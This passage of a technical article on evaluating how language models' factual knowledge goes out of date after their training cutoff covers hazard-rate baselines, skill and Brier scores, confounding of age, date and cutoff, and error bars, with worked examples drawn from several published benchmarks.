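The basic estimate is

ρ = number of changes ÷ total years of observation.

Every fact contributes its years of observation, including facts that have not changed yet. Statisticians call the unchanged facts *right-censored*, which *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* defines as meaning that only a lower bound on their lifetime is known. If a chief executive has been in the job for nine years, the evaluator knows only that the term will last at least nine years.

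Leaving out the unchanged cases can badly distort the estimate. NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, has data from a test of 20 units. Ten failed after 54 to 386 hours, and the other ten were still working when the test stopped at 500 hours. The 20 units ran for 7,771 hours in total, or 777 hours per failure. Counting only the failed units gives 277 hours per failure, which makes the failure rate look 2.8 times as high. An evaluator would make the same mistake by averaging only completed terms in office and leaving out current office-holders.

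The standard error of the rate ρ is roughly ρ divided by the square root of the number of changes, which follows from the formula in ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential MLE Solution with Right Censored Data*. The rate of 0.15 for Pennsylvania's governors is based on only three changes, so its standard error is 0.09, and one office's history is not enough for a precise estimate. AFIT's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data*, a guide for military equipment testers, notes that the usual method has trouble with small samples and with tests in which nothing fails, and uses Bayesian methods instead.

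For facts, a simple Bayesian estimate combines each fact's own history with the average for its kind:

ρ for one fact = (its changes + k × average rate) ÷ (its years of observation + k).

Here k is how many years of evidence the average counts as. Suppose k is 10 and the average rate is 0.15. A fact with no changes in twenty years gets a rate of 0.05 instead of zero, and one with five changes gets 0.22 instead of 0.25. The evaluator can choose k by testing which value would have best predicted changes in an earlier period that also ended before the boundary.

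Past rates of change help predict which facts will change. Elbadry and colleagues tested their hazard formula on questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. In pairs of one fact that later changed and one that didn't, the formula gave the changed fact the higher score 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When both facts were of the same kind, the figure was 81% for head coaches, 79% for heads of government, 72% for chairs and 65% for owners. These figures only measure ranking. Doubling every hazard rate would keep the order the same but make the predicted chances of change far too high, so an evaluator also needs to check that, for example, about 20% of facts given a 20% chance of changing actually change.

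### When the rate changes with age

The formula exp(−ρL) assumes that a fact is equally likely to change whether it is one month or ten years old. Computing the rate separately for younger and older cases tests this assumption. In the NIST data, units failed at a rate of 1.1 per thousand hours during their first 250 hours and 1.6 during the next 250. With only five failures in each period, that difference could easily be due to chance.

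Facts may more often become less likely to change the longer they have held. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) modelled how long values in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 patient records lasted before a meaningfully different value replaced them. In every Wikipedia group and nine of the ten patient groups, the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients take for a planned course. The patient records came from a simulator, so those results partly reflect how its developers programmed it. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to facts about the world.

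Karhade used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a value lasts at least t years is exp(−(t/τ)^κ). The parameter τ sets the typical lifetime, and κ sets how the hazard rate changes with age. At κ = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. For a fact that was already a years old at the boundary, the probability of no change is

exp((a/τ)^κ − ((a + L)/τ)^κ).

With τ = 6 years and κ = 0.7, a fact that had just changed at the cutoff has a 68% chance of lasting another 18 months, while one that was already ten years old then has an 86% chance. If ages vary this much, a single rate of change gives a poor baseline for both new and old facts, so an evaluator with enough dated histories should fit the more flexible curve.

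### A worked example with 1,000 facts

Suppose an evaluator asks about 1,000 facts at a lead time of 18 months, and 200 of them have changed since the boundary. The hazard rate that fits this outcome is

ρ = −ln(0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.149, or about 0.15 per year.

Dividing 200 changes by 1,500 years of observation would give 0.133, which is too low because a fact stops contributing time once it has changed. Setting the baseline from the outcome would be hindsight, so this example assumes that the histories before the boundary also gave a rate of 0.149 per year, from 1,490 changes in 10,000 years of observation.

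The model knew 90% of the facts at the boundary and never anticipates a change. If it was equally likely to know the facts that later changed and those that didn't, its answers divide as follows:

| | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew the boundary value | 720 right | 180 stale answers |
| Model didn't know it | 80 recall errors | 20 recall errors |

The model's accuracy is 72%, compared with 90% at the boundary, so its staleness loss is 18 percentage points. Recall errors account for the other 10 points of its 28% error. A persistence forecast has perfect recall of the boundary key and gets 800 facts right, or 80%. The model's skill score is therefore

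1 − 0.28/0.20 = −0.4.

The model makes 40% more errors than a printed list from the boundary date. The extra errors all come from recall, because the printed list is also out of date and gets all 200 changed facts wrong. The skill score and the staleness loss therefore measure different things, and an evaluator should report both.

To isolate the model's ability to anticipate changes, the evaluator can use the model's own answers for the boundary date, collected with the "as of" questions described earlier, as the reference. Repeating those answers 18 months later gives an accuracy of 72%, the same as the model's, so its skill score against this reference is zero. If the model had also named the new holder for 30 of the changed facts, its accuracy would be 75%. Its skill score would then be 0.11 against its own boundary-date answers and −0.25 against the true list, which indicates that the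 model predicts some changes but had too many gaps in its knowledge at the boundary date.

A schedule-aware baseline, which also applies changes announced in advance, makes the test harder. Suppose that for 60 of the 200 changes, sources from before the boundary had already named the successor and the date. The baseline then gets 860 facts right, and the original model's skill score falls from −0.4 to 1 − 0.28/0.14 = −1, which means the model made twice as many errors as the baseline.

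The staleness loss also depends on which facts the model knew. If it knew only 160 of the 200 facts that later changed and 740 of the other 800, its accuracy after the changes would be 74% and its staleness loss 16 points. Knowing fewer of the facts that later changed may make the model look as if it ages more slowly.

### What it costs to ignore age

Suppose the model states 95% confidence in every answer. For the 72% that are right, the squared error is 0.05², and for the 28% that are wrong it is 0.95². Its Brier score is

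0.72 × 0.0025 + 0.28 × 0.9025 = 0.2545.

If the model gave the same answers with 72% confidence, the score would be 0.2016. The gap of 0.053 comes from overconfidence. This gap is the reliability term in Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The term is the average difference in Brier score between the forecasts as issued and the same forecasts after recalibration. When the stated confidence is the same for every answer, it equals the squared difference between confidence and accuracy, here (0.95 − 0.72)².

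Nobody could know at the boundary that accuracy would be exactly 72%, but the hazard rate gives a close estimate. Multiplying the model's 95% confidence by the 80% chance that a fact hasn't changed gives a forecast of 76%, with a Brier score of 0.2032. Discounting for age removes 0.051 of the 0.053 excess in the Brier score. The remainder comes from the model's overconfidence at the boundary, where its confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 90%.

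These scores measure how well the model judges its own answers, and they can't be used to compare it with a baseline that gives different answers. A model that named the wrong person every time with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. For a fair comparison, both forecasts have to give a probability for the same statement, such as "the person who held this office at the boundary still holds it". Across the 1,000 facts, the scores on such statements would be:

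| Probability of no change | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% (persistence) | 0.2000 |
| 95% (model) | 0.1825 |
| 80% (hazard-discounted persistence) | 0.1600 |

The model's skill score is +0.09 against plain persistence and −0.14 against the discounted version. It beats plain persistence only because it assigns a small probability to change, and that probability is still too low. The evaluator should report the negative score, since Murphy advises using the most accurate naive forecast as the baseline.

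### Mixing fast- and slow-changing facts

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 facts are slow-changing and 500 are fast-changing, and that 20 of the slow ones and 180 of the fast ones changed. A forecaster who knows only these two rates would give a 96% probability of no change to each slow fact and 64% to each fast one. The Brier score is 0.1344, and the skill score against the single 80% baseline is 0.16. This apparent skill comes from knowing, for example, that coaches leave more often than senior judges, even though the forecaster has no idea which coach will leave.

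Hamill and Juras (2006) warn that skill scores for weather forecasts can be misleading for the same reason when researchers pool places or seasons where an event is common with others where it is rare. Giving each kind of fact its own hazard rate in the baseline fixes this problem. The forecaster above then scores zero, and a forecaster must know something about particular facts to earn a positive score.

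A single pooled rate also becomes less accurate at longer lead times. In the example, it predicts that 47% of the facts will be unchanged after five years, but the two separate rates give 55%. Most of the fast-changing facts have changed by then, so the facts still unchanged are mainly slow-changing ones. Their average rate of change therefore falls with time, even though each group's rate is constant. This effect could produce part of the pattern that Karhade found, although sorting facts into groups with similar behaviour should have reduced it.

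### When the reference makes almost no errors

A skill score divides by the reference's error, so it becomes extreme when persistence is nearly always right. If the model knew 90% of the facts in each group, its skill score is −0.18 on the fast-changing facts but −2.4 on the slow-changing ones, where persistence is wrong about only 4%. The average of the two scores is −1.3, while adding up the errors before dividing gives the −0.4 found earlier. Adding up the errors first is better for an overall score because a few stable facts then can't dominate the result.

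The same effect makes the model's skill score improve as its knowledge ages:

| Lead time | Persistence accuracy | Model accuracy | Staleness loss (points) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98.8% | 88.9% | 1.1 | −8.0 |
| 18 months | 80.0% | 72.0% | 18.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 years | 47.5% | 42.7% | 47.3 | −0.09 |

Persistence has become so inaccurate that the model's recall errors matter less by comparison, but the model is no better at forecasting. An evaluator who plots skill against lead time should therefore also show the error rates of both the model and persistence. At very short lead times, the difference in accuracy is clearer than the ratio.

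Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a model is tested on 50 slow-changing facts. It gets five of the unchanged facts wrong and repeats the old value for any that change. The skill score is −5 if one fact changes, −1.7 if three change, and undefined if none do. CAWCR's guide warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples. Resampling the facts, as described earlier for measured boundaries, would show how widely the score varies.

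Repeating a test over several periods reduces the risk that one unusual period determines the result, but each period may then contain few errors from the reference forecast. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, predicted daily levels of airborne particles in Elche, Spain, up to seven days ahead. In a single test on 2023, the machine-learning method XGBoost beat persistence at every lead time, with skill scores from 0.23 to 0.30. When the researchers repeated the test month by month from 2020 to 2023, retraining the model each time, its average skill one day ahead was −0.19. A few calm months with very small persistence errors can lower such an average, but the reversal seems real because XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months and its median skill was also negative. An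 older statistical method that tracks recent values and weekly patterns had positive average skill at every lead time.

For language models, the equivalent risk is a test period with an unusual number of elections or resignations. An evaluator can't give a model many different cutoff dates, but can run the persistence baseline starting from the same month in each of the previous ten years. If the baseline's accuracy over 18 months usually lies between 78% and 88%, the evaluator should not treat a single period's result near either end of that range as typical.

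### Getting credit for "unchanged"

A high score on facts that rarely change may show nothing about what a model knows. FinDendro, the benchmark of dated financial facts used earlier to find models' boundaries, has two controls for this. The first excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The answer options are about one typical monthly change apart, and for 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to the previous month's value was correct. Excluding these left Qian and colleagues with 1,007 numerical facts for the knowledge score.

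The second control is for Federal Reserve decisions to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them unchanged. "Unchanged" is right in 78% of months, so a model could score 78% by always choosing it. Qian and colleagues instead use *balanced accuracy*, which is the share of right answers for each of the three outcomes, averaged across the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" gets 100% on one outcome and 0% on the other two, for a score of 33%.

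Suppose that 78 of 100 months had no change, 12 had a rise and 10 had a cut, and that a model gets all 78 unchanged months, six of the rises and two of the cuts right. Its ordinary accuracy is 86%, but its balanced accuracy is 57%. Always answering "unchanged" would have produced 22 errors, and the model made 14, so its skill score is 0.36. Unlike ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy and the skill score show that the model did better than always giving the most common answer.

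FinDendro's controls suit its purpose of testing whether a model remembers a particular month. They are less suitable for measuring how often an ageing model misleads its users, because that requires unchanged facts in their real proportions. Balanced accuracy, for example, gives ten rate cuts as much weight as 78 months without a change. To measure staleness, it is better to keep the unchanged facts and count them as correct answers for the persistence baseline.

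FinDendro's baseline also starts from the previous month's value, while persistence for a frozen model starts from the boundary. The gap in accuracy between the two grows quickly with lead time. If "unchanged" were right in 78% of months and each month were independent, the chance of no rate change in a year would be 5%. The true figure is higher because central banks tend to leave rates alone for long periods and then move them several times in succession. An evaluator should therefore compute the persistence baseline's accuracy at each lead time from the actual history rather than extrapolate from the monthly figure.

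## Measuring how accuracy falls with time since the cutoff

The skill scores in the previous section describe a model at one lead time. Scores at many lead times form an ageing curve, which shows how quickly the model's answers go out of date. The curve is harder to interpret than a single score because the questions and the world also change as lead time increases.

### Three ways to vary lead time

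An evaluator can lengthen the lead time by asking about later dates or by using models with earlier boundaries.

*Tracking* tests one model month after month. The model stays the same, but later questions may be harder or cover a more eventful period.

In a *same-day comparison*, several models answer the same questions about the same date. However, the models with the earliest cutoffs are usually from an older generation and would probably score lower even on facts that never change.

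*Bracketing* means asking two models about a fact that changed on a known date, one with a cutoff before the change and one with a cutoff after it. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, so models with cutoffs in September 2022 and September 2023 would bracket that change. The fact counts as changed for the older model and unchanged for the newer one, as in the labels of Elbadry and colleagues.

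### Why age, date and generation can't all be separated

For a language model, lead time (L), question date (T) and boundary (B) are related by L = T − B, so nobody can vary one while holding the other two fixed. Researchers who study people have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth, which correspond to L, T and B.

Suppose that every model loses 10 percentage points of accuracy per year of lead time, and that nothing else matters. The effect on accuracy is

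−10 × L = −10 × T + 10 × B.

The right-hand side describes a different world, in which a model's age has no effect on its accuracy. Scores fall by 10 points each year because the questions get harder, and each extra year of training data raises a model's score by 10 points. The two worlds produce identical scores for every model on every date, so more data can't show which one is real. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that infinitely many combinations of the three effects fit the data equally well until the researcher adds an assumption.

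Only the linear parts of the effects can be mistaken for each other. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) notes that the data can still separate the non-linear parts, such as bends and jumps. If five models with different cutoff dates each show a sudden drop at their own cutoff, a steady rise in question difficulty can't be the reason. A sharp drop at the cutoff is therefore much better evidence of ageing than a smooth decline.

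### What bracketing gains

Bracketing holds the question and its date fixed, so harder questions and a more eventful period can't explain the difference between the two models. The newer model may still be better in general. To allow for this, the evaluator also asks both models about facts that didn't change, as in this invented example:

| | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
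| Facts that changed between the boundaries | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| Facts that didn't change | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The newer model is 10 points better on the unchanged facts, so 55 points of its lead on the changed facts are left to attribute to the position of the boundary. This subtraction assumes that the newer model's general advantage is the same on both kinds of fact. The evaluator can check this by comparing two models of different generations whose boundaries both fall after the change. If the newer one's lead is much larger on the changed facts than on the unchanged ones, the assumption is wrong.

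*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) used bracketing but did not test unchanged facts. Its 363 multiple-choice questions covered recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer version, scored significantly lower than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 90%.

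The study concludes that the gain comes from the period the training data covers, not just from model size. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the three successful models were also newer and more capable. Asking the models about unchanged recommendations would have shown how much of the gap came from general ability. All 363 questions also come from revisions to one heavily publicized guideline, so the result may not apply to less publicized medical advice.

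The cleanest comparison would use models that differ only in their training dates. Families such as ChronoGPT and DatedGPT come close, but when Qian and colleagues tested these models on financial facts, the models had learned too few of them for accuracy to fall at the cutoff.

### GPT-4 Turbo and US inflation

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. They repeated the request every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025. The model had no web access.

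In October 2025, the researchers also sent it backdated prompts, which told it to assume a date between January 2019 and April 2024 and to use no later information. They took April 2023 as the model's cutoff, although an OpenAI page gives December 2023. For each month, they averaged the model's forecasts of that month's inflation and compared them with nowcasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The mean squared errors were:

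| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| Backdated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live test, when its lead time was longest, but inflation was also much steadier by then, which made it easier to forecast. Between the first period and the last, the model's error fell by 63%, while the Cleveland Fed's fell by 89%. The Cleveland Fed received new data throughout, and the model fell behind it even though the model's own error shrank.

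If a model's errors rise during a turbulent period and an up-to-date forecaster's errors rise just as much, the cause is probably the turbulence rather than the model's outdated knowledge.

The highest ratio comes from the middle period, so the ratios don't show a steady decline in accuracy over time. They are also sensitive to small changes in the Cleveland Fed's error, which was close to zero in the last two periods. The model's errors about the direction of inflation followed a similar pattern. Before the assumed cutoff, it was wrong about whether inflation would rise or fall in 24% of months, compared with 18% for the Cleveland Fed. In the live test, the model was wrong in 54% of months and the Cleveland Fed in 15%.

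GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate than a forecaster with current data, but far more accurate than a persistence forecast, which assumes no change after the model's cutoff. US inflation was about 4.9% in April 2023, the assumed cutoff, and between roughly 2.3% and 3.3% during the live test, so repeating the April 2023 figure would have given an error of about two points. GPT-4 Turbo's typical error was 0.28 points.

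Some of that accuracy may have come from the prompt. The live prompt included the line "Jan2024: 3.2%" to show the required format, and this figure was close to the true one for that month. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have treated the example as information. An evaluator can avoid this by using a placeholder such as "X.X%".

The model's longer forecasts hardly responded to events. Its predicted paths for the next twelve months started at about the same level and ran nearly parallel, no matter when the researchers asked for them. One would expect this from a frozen model that is given the new date but no information about what has happened since its cutoff.

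### Why backdated tests hide the decline

Qian and colleagues found that backdated prompts barely change a model's accuracy, so the prompts aren't an easy way to get a long ageing curve. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) explain in *The Memorization Problem* why such prompts can't work for events before the model's real cutoff.

The evaluator wants to know what a model trained only on text up to the earlier date would have answered, but the available model was also trained on later text. If its forecast is correct, it may have reasoned well from the earlier information or recalled the outcome. A wrong forecast doesn't show that the model is ignorant of the outcome, because it may be imitating a forecaster who is.

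Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore all information after 2010 and predict whether US GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before the pretend cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023, its accuracy was 40%. A plot of accuracy against time since the pretend cutoff would therefore have shown no decline for more than a decade.

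At most nine quarterly figures came out between the cutoff and the paper's latest version, so the 40% accuracy must rest on very few quarters, probably two right answers out of five. Five quarters are enough to rule out an accuracy of 98%, which would produce a result that poor only about once in 13,000 tries, but far too few to show whether the model forecasts better than a coin toss. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using such small samples to confirm a backdated result, because the samples can't show whether it came from skill or undetected memory.

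ChatMacro gives a clear example of the problem. Alam and colleagues set the date to May 2021 and asked the model for inflation a year later, and 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but the true figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably prevent recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

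These problems are one reason why most of the evidence on long lead times comes from old models.

### Five years of questions from the news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a collection of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles dated January 2020 to December 2024. Each question asks for an outcome its article reported, such as which New York Mets player would go on the injured list before a game in May 2024. About half are yes-or-no questions, and the rest have four options.

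Over the period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice ones. The paper gives these drops as 21.55% and 11.33% of the starting accuracy. In percentage points, they are 13.9 and 6.6.

Some of the yes-or-no decline comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues count as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B scored only 36% in 2024, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often declined to answer. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. For the five models with known cutoffs, they were:

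| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sept 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

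Most of the events of 2023 fall after GPT-4's cutoff but before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Between questions about 2022 and questions about 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 10.4 points and Claude's by 5.0. Both models answered the same questions, so harder questions could explain the 5.0 points common to both falls, but not easily GPT-4's other 5.4. If the questions were independent, the standard error of that 5.4-point difference would be about 1.8 points. The questions about 2024 extend past Claude's cutoff too, and from 2023 to 2024 Claude's accuracy fell more than GPT-4's, by 7.5 points compared with 4.7. Claude's stated cutoff seems accurate enough for this comparison, since Pęzik and colleagues placed the model's last change point in March 2024.

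Ageing can't explain all of the decline, though. All five models lost accuracy in 2022. The four with cutoffs in 2023 or 2024 fell by 3.4 to 3.9 points. GPT-3.5, the only one whose cutoff had already passed, fell by 6.0, so more than half of its loss that year may have been unrelated to its cutoff.

Dai and colleagues noticed that every model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions began to fall faster around September 2021. They suggest that many training datasets contain more text from before that date, and that websites made later text scarcer by blocking the software that collects it.

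They also describe the decline as steeper after the cutoff for many models, but their table of year-on-year changes shows this in only six of ten cases (five models, each with two question types). The table is also hard to interpret. For Claude's multiple-choice answers, it gives an average change of −6.3% before the cutoff, −11.8% after it and −5.0% overall, although the overall average should lie between the other two.

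In another test, Dai and colleagues gave the models the article that contained the answer. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles. The researchers conclude that the models' internal representations of language and the world were out of date. Changes in the questions could also have contributed to the decline. From October 2024, they used newer models to write and filter the questions, so the last three months are less comparable with the rest.

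### Clinical guidelines with no drop at the cutoff

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on changes in clinical guidelines. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions, each based on a difference between an old version of a guideline and the latest one. The answer options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible treatments and "I don't know". The latest versions date from 2008 to 2026.

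GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 17% of the time. GPT-5 chose them 71% and 15% of the time. When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the latest guideline, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text because other articles have had less time to cite them.

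We can't separate the effects of age and date from a straight-line decline, because it could come from thin coverage of recent medicine or from newer guidelines covering more specialized points. The absence of a drop is also weaker evidence than it seems. With about 38 questions per guideline year on average, a yearly accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about seven points, so even a 15-point drop could be hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers presented each question with its options in three different orders, but this doesn't increase the number of guideline changes tested.

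Accuracy on medical guidelines may also not drop sharply at the cutoff. Medical societies usually change their advice after clinical trials report results, so a model may have been trained on the evidence for a recommendation that became official after its cutoff. In the study of infectious-disease guidelines, the contrast between older and newer models was much sharper for COVID-19 treatment, which had extremely heavy coverage.

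Guan and colleagues also asked what the older guideline recommended, naming its year. Accuracy was 25% to 54% of that for the current version. Some of the high scores on current guidelines may therefore reflect a general tendency to choose the more modern treatment, which would raise scores even on guidelines issued after the cutoff.

### Are recent questions harder?

One way to test whether newer questions are harder is to use problems whose answers don't depend on the news. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models riddles, ciphers and logic problems from a puzzle website. All nine scored lower on 56 puzzles from May and June 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier.

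Accuracy on the recent puzzles fell by an average of 11 points for the six models whose stated cutoffs came before those puzzles. It fell by an average of 15 points for the other three models, which had cutoffs in June 2026 and could have seen some of the recent puzzles in training. Passing the cutoff can't explain the drop in these three. The newer puzzles may be harder, or older ones may have appeared in the training text more often. With so few recent puzzles, each model's drop has a standard error of about eight points, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to separate the two explanations.

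The measured change in accuracy also depends on the format of the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, made two kinds of questions from mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the models' cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models. On problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points across eight models.

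A test that switches from copied text to rewritten problems partway through could therefore create a decline or hide one. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8 points for the rise, but this interval treats 16 averages, one for each model in each subject, as independent. The correct interval is probably wider, because all eight models answered the same questions and would have improved together if the later problems happened to be easier.

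### Thin coverage of recent changes

Software libraries are a good test of thin coverage because their developers record every change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on functions from 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries. Some functions stayed the same in every version, while others appeared, disappeared or changed.

Accuracy on the unchanged functions stayed nearly flat from the oldest version to the newest, while accuracy on the changing ones fell. A general rise in difficulty should have lowered both. Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the models' cutoffs didn't explain the decline either. They attribute it to training on a mixture of versions without any indication of which version each piece of code belongs to. Newer versions have had less time to accumulate examples, so the training data probably contains more code for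 older ones.

Accuracy fell at nearly the same rate for all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, although their overall scores differed. The best models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on unchanged functions and 86.1% on changing ones, compared with 80.2% and 68.9% for the largest Qwen3.5 model.

These errors are recall errors when the change came before the boundary. An evaluator who compares accuracy long before the boundary with accuracy after it will wrongly count them as staleness loss. A better method is to fit the trend before the boundary, extend it past the boundary and measure how far the later scores fall below it. Suppose accuracy was falling by three points a year before the boundary, stood at 80% there and is 65% a year later. The trend predicts 77%, so the extra loss is 12 points instead of 15.

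*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a forecasting site and found that newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT were more accurate but declined faster after release. The faster decline may simply reflect their higher starting accuracy. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that starts at 75% has 50 points to lose, while one that starts at 45% has 20. If both lose two-fifths of their advantage over guessing, the better model falls by 20 points and the other by eight. Reporting the share of the advantage that remains makes the two comparable.

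### When one election changes forty answers

A test of 200 questions includes 40 about the ministers of one country, where an election replaced all of them shortly after the model's boundary. The model names the old minister every time. It gets 136 of the other 160 questions right, for an overall accuracy of 68%. The usual standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) = 3.3 points.

This is much too small because 40 of the errors have a single cause. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator puts questions that share a cause into one cluster and calculates

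standard error = √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²) ÷ number of questions,

where a deviation is the score on a question, 0 or 1, minus the average score. The election's total deviation is 40 × (0 − 0.68) = −27.2, which contributes 740 after squaring. The other 160 questions are each their own cluster and contribute only 25 altogether. The standard error is √765 ÷ 200, or 13.8 points, more than four times the first figure.

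Resampling shows a similar problem. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters at random instead of single questions. In this example, about 37% of the samples would leave out the election and give an accuracy near 85%. Another 37% would include it once and give about 68%, and the rest would include it at least twice and give 57% or less. One event affects the result so much that a single margin of error is misleading. The evaluator should report the accuracy with and without the election.

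Clusters matter just as much when comparing two models. Suppose a second model scores 75% on the same test. It names 14 of the new ministers, and each model gets ten of the other questions right that the other model gets wrong. The gap of seven points has a different standard error under each method:

| Method | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the models as separate samples | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
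| Compare them question by question | 2.9 points | 2.4 |
| Compare them by question and cluster the election | 6.0 points | 1.2 |

A ratio above about 2 is usually called statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question is more precise because both face the same easy and hard questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for this comparison as the standard deviation of the per-question score differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here, the entire gap between the models comes from one election, although this method alone would suggest a real difference between them.

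Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct margin of error is twice as wide as the reported one.

### Comparing two forecasters over time

Errors can also be correlated from one month to the next. If a frozen model doesn't know about a fall in energy prices, its inflation forecasts may be too high for half a year. The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, accounts for this correlation when comparing two forecasters.

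For each month, the evaluator calculates d, the first forecaster's squared error minus the second's. The test statistic is

DM = average of d ÷ √(V ÷ number of months),

V = variance of d + 2 × (sum of the covariances between d and its own earlier values).

The covariances measure how similar the differences are one month apart, two months apart and so on. For forecasts made h months ahead, the standard rule is to include covariances for gaps of up to h − 1 months. If d has no relationship with its earlier values, V is just the variance.

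In ChatMacro's live test, the average of d was 0.080 − 0.011 = 0.069 over 14 months. Alam and colleagues report no significance test, and the averages alone aren't enough to calculate one. Suppose the standard deviation of d was 0.10. If d were uncorrelated from month to month, DM would be 2.6, above the value of about 2.2 needed for significance at the 5% level with 14 observations. If d had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month and 0.25 with the month before that, V would be 2.5 times as large and DM would be only 1.6, so the same average gap could easily be due to chance.

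The published errors of direction allow a rougher test that doesn't assume a standard deviation. In the live period, GPT-4 Turbo got the direction of the monthly change wrong in seven of 13 months, and the Cleveland Fed got it wrong in two. The test counts only the months in which exactly one of them was wrong. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven between 6% and 18% of the time, depending on how many of their errors fell in the same months, so the live test alone doesn't clearly establish a difference in how often they get the direction wrong.

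Adding the previous twelve months raises the totals to 15 errors for the model and three for the Cleveland Fed, and the probability falls below 1%. This calculation still assumes that the months are independent. It also relies on backdated forecasts, but any leaked information should have helped the model.

For office-holders and other facts, the evaluator can use Brier scores instead of squared errors. If the evaluator averages the difference between the two forecasters' scores over all of a month's questions, there is one value of d per month, so an election that changes forty answers affects one value instead of forty.

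Long lead times make the standard rule for V impractical. A model whose cutoff was 14 months ago is in effect forecasting 14 months ahead, so the rule requires 13 covariances, and 14 monthly values are too few to estimate them. In practice, evaluators include only the first few covariances and give less weight to those at longer gaps, but the estimate of V remains uncertain when the series is short.

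The test also assumes that the average gap between the forecasters is stable, but a frozen model should fall further behind a forecaster who keeps receiving news. A single average over two years could hide a small gap at first and a large one later. With enough months of data, the evaluator can fit a line to d against lead time and test its slope, using the same allowance for related months. A positive slope means the frozen model is falling further behind.

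## Deciding which answers to look up

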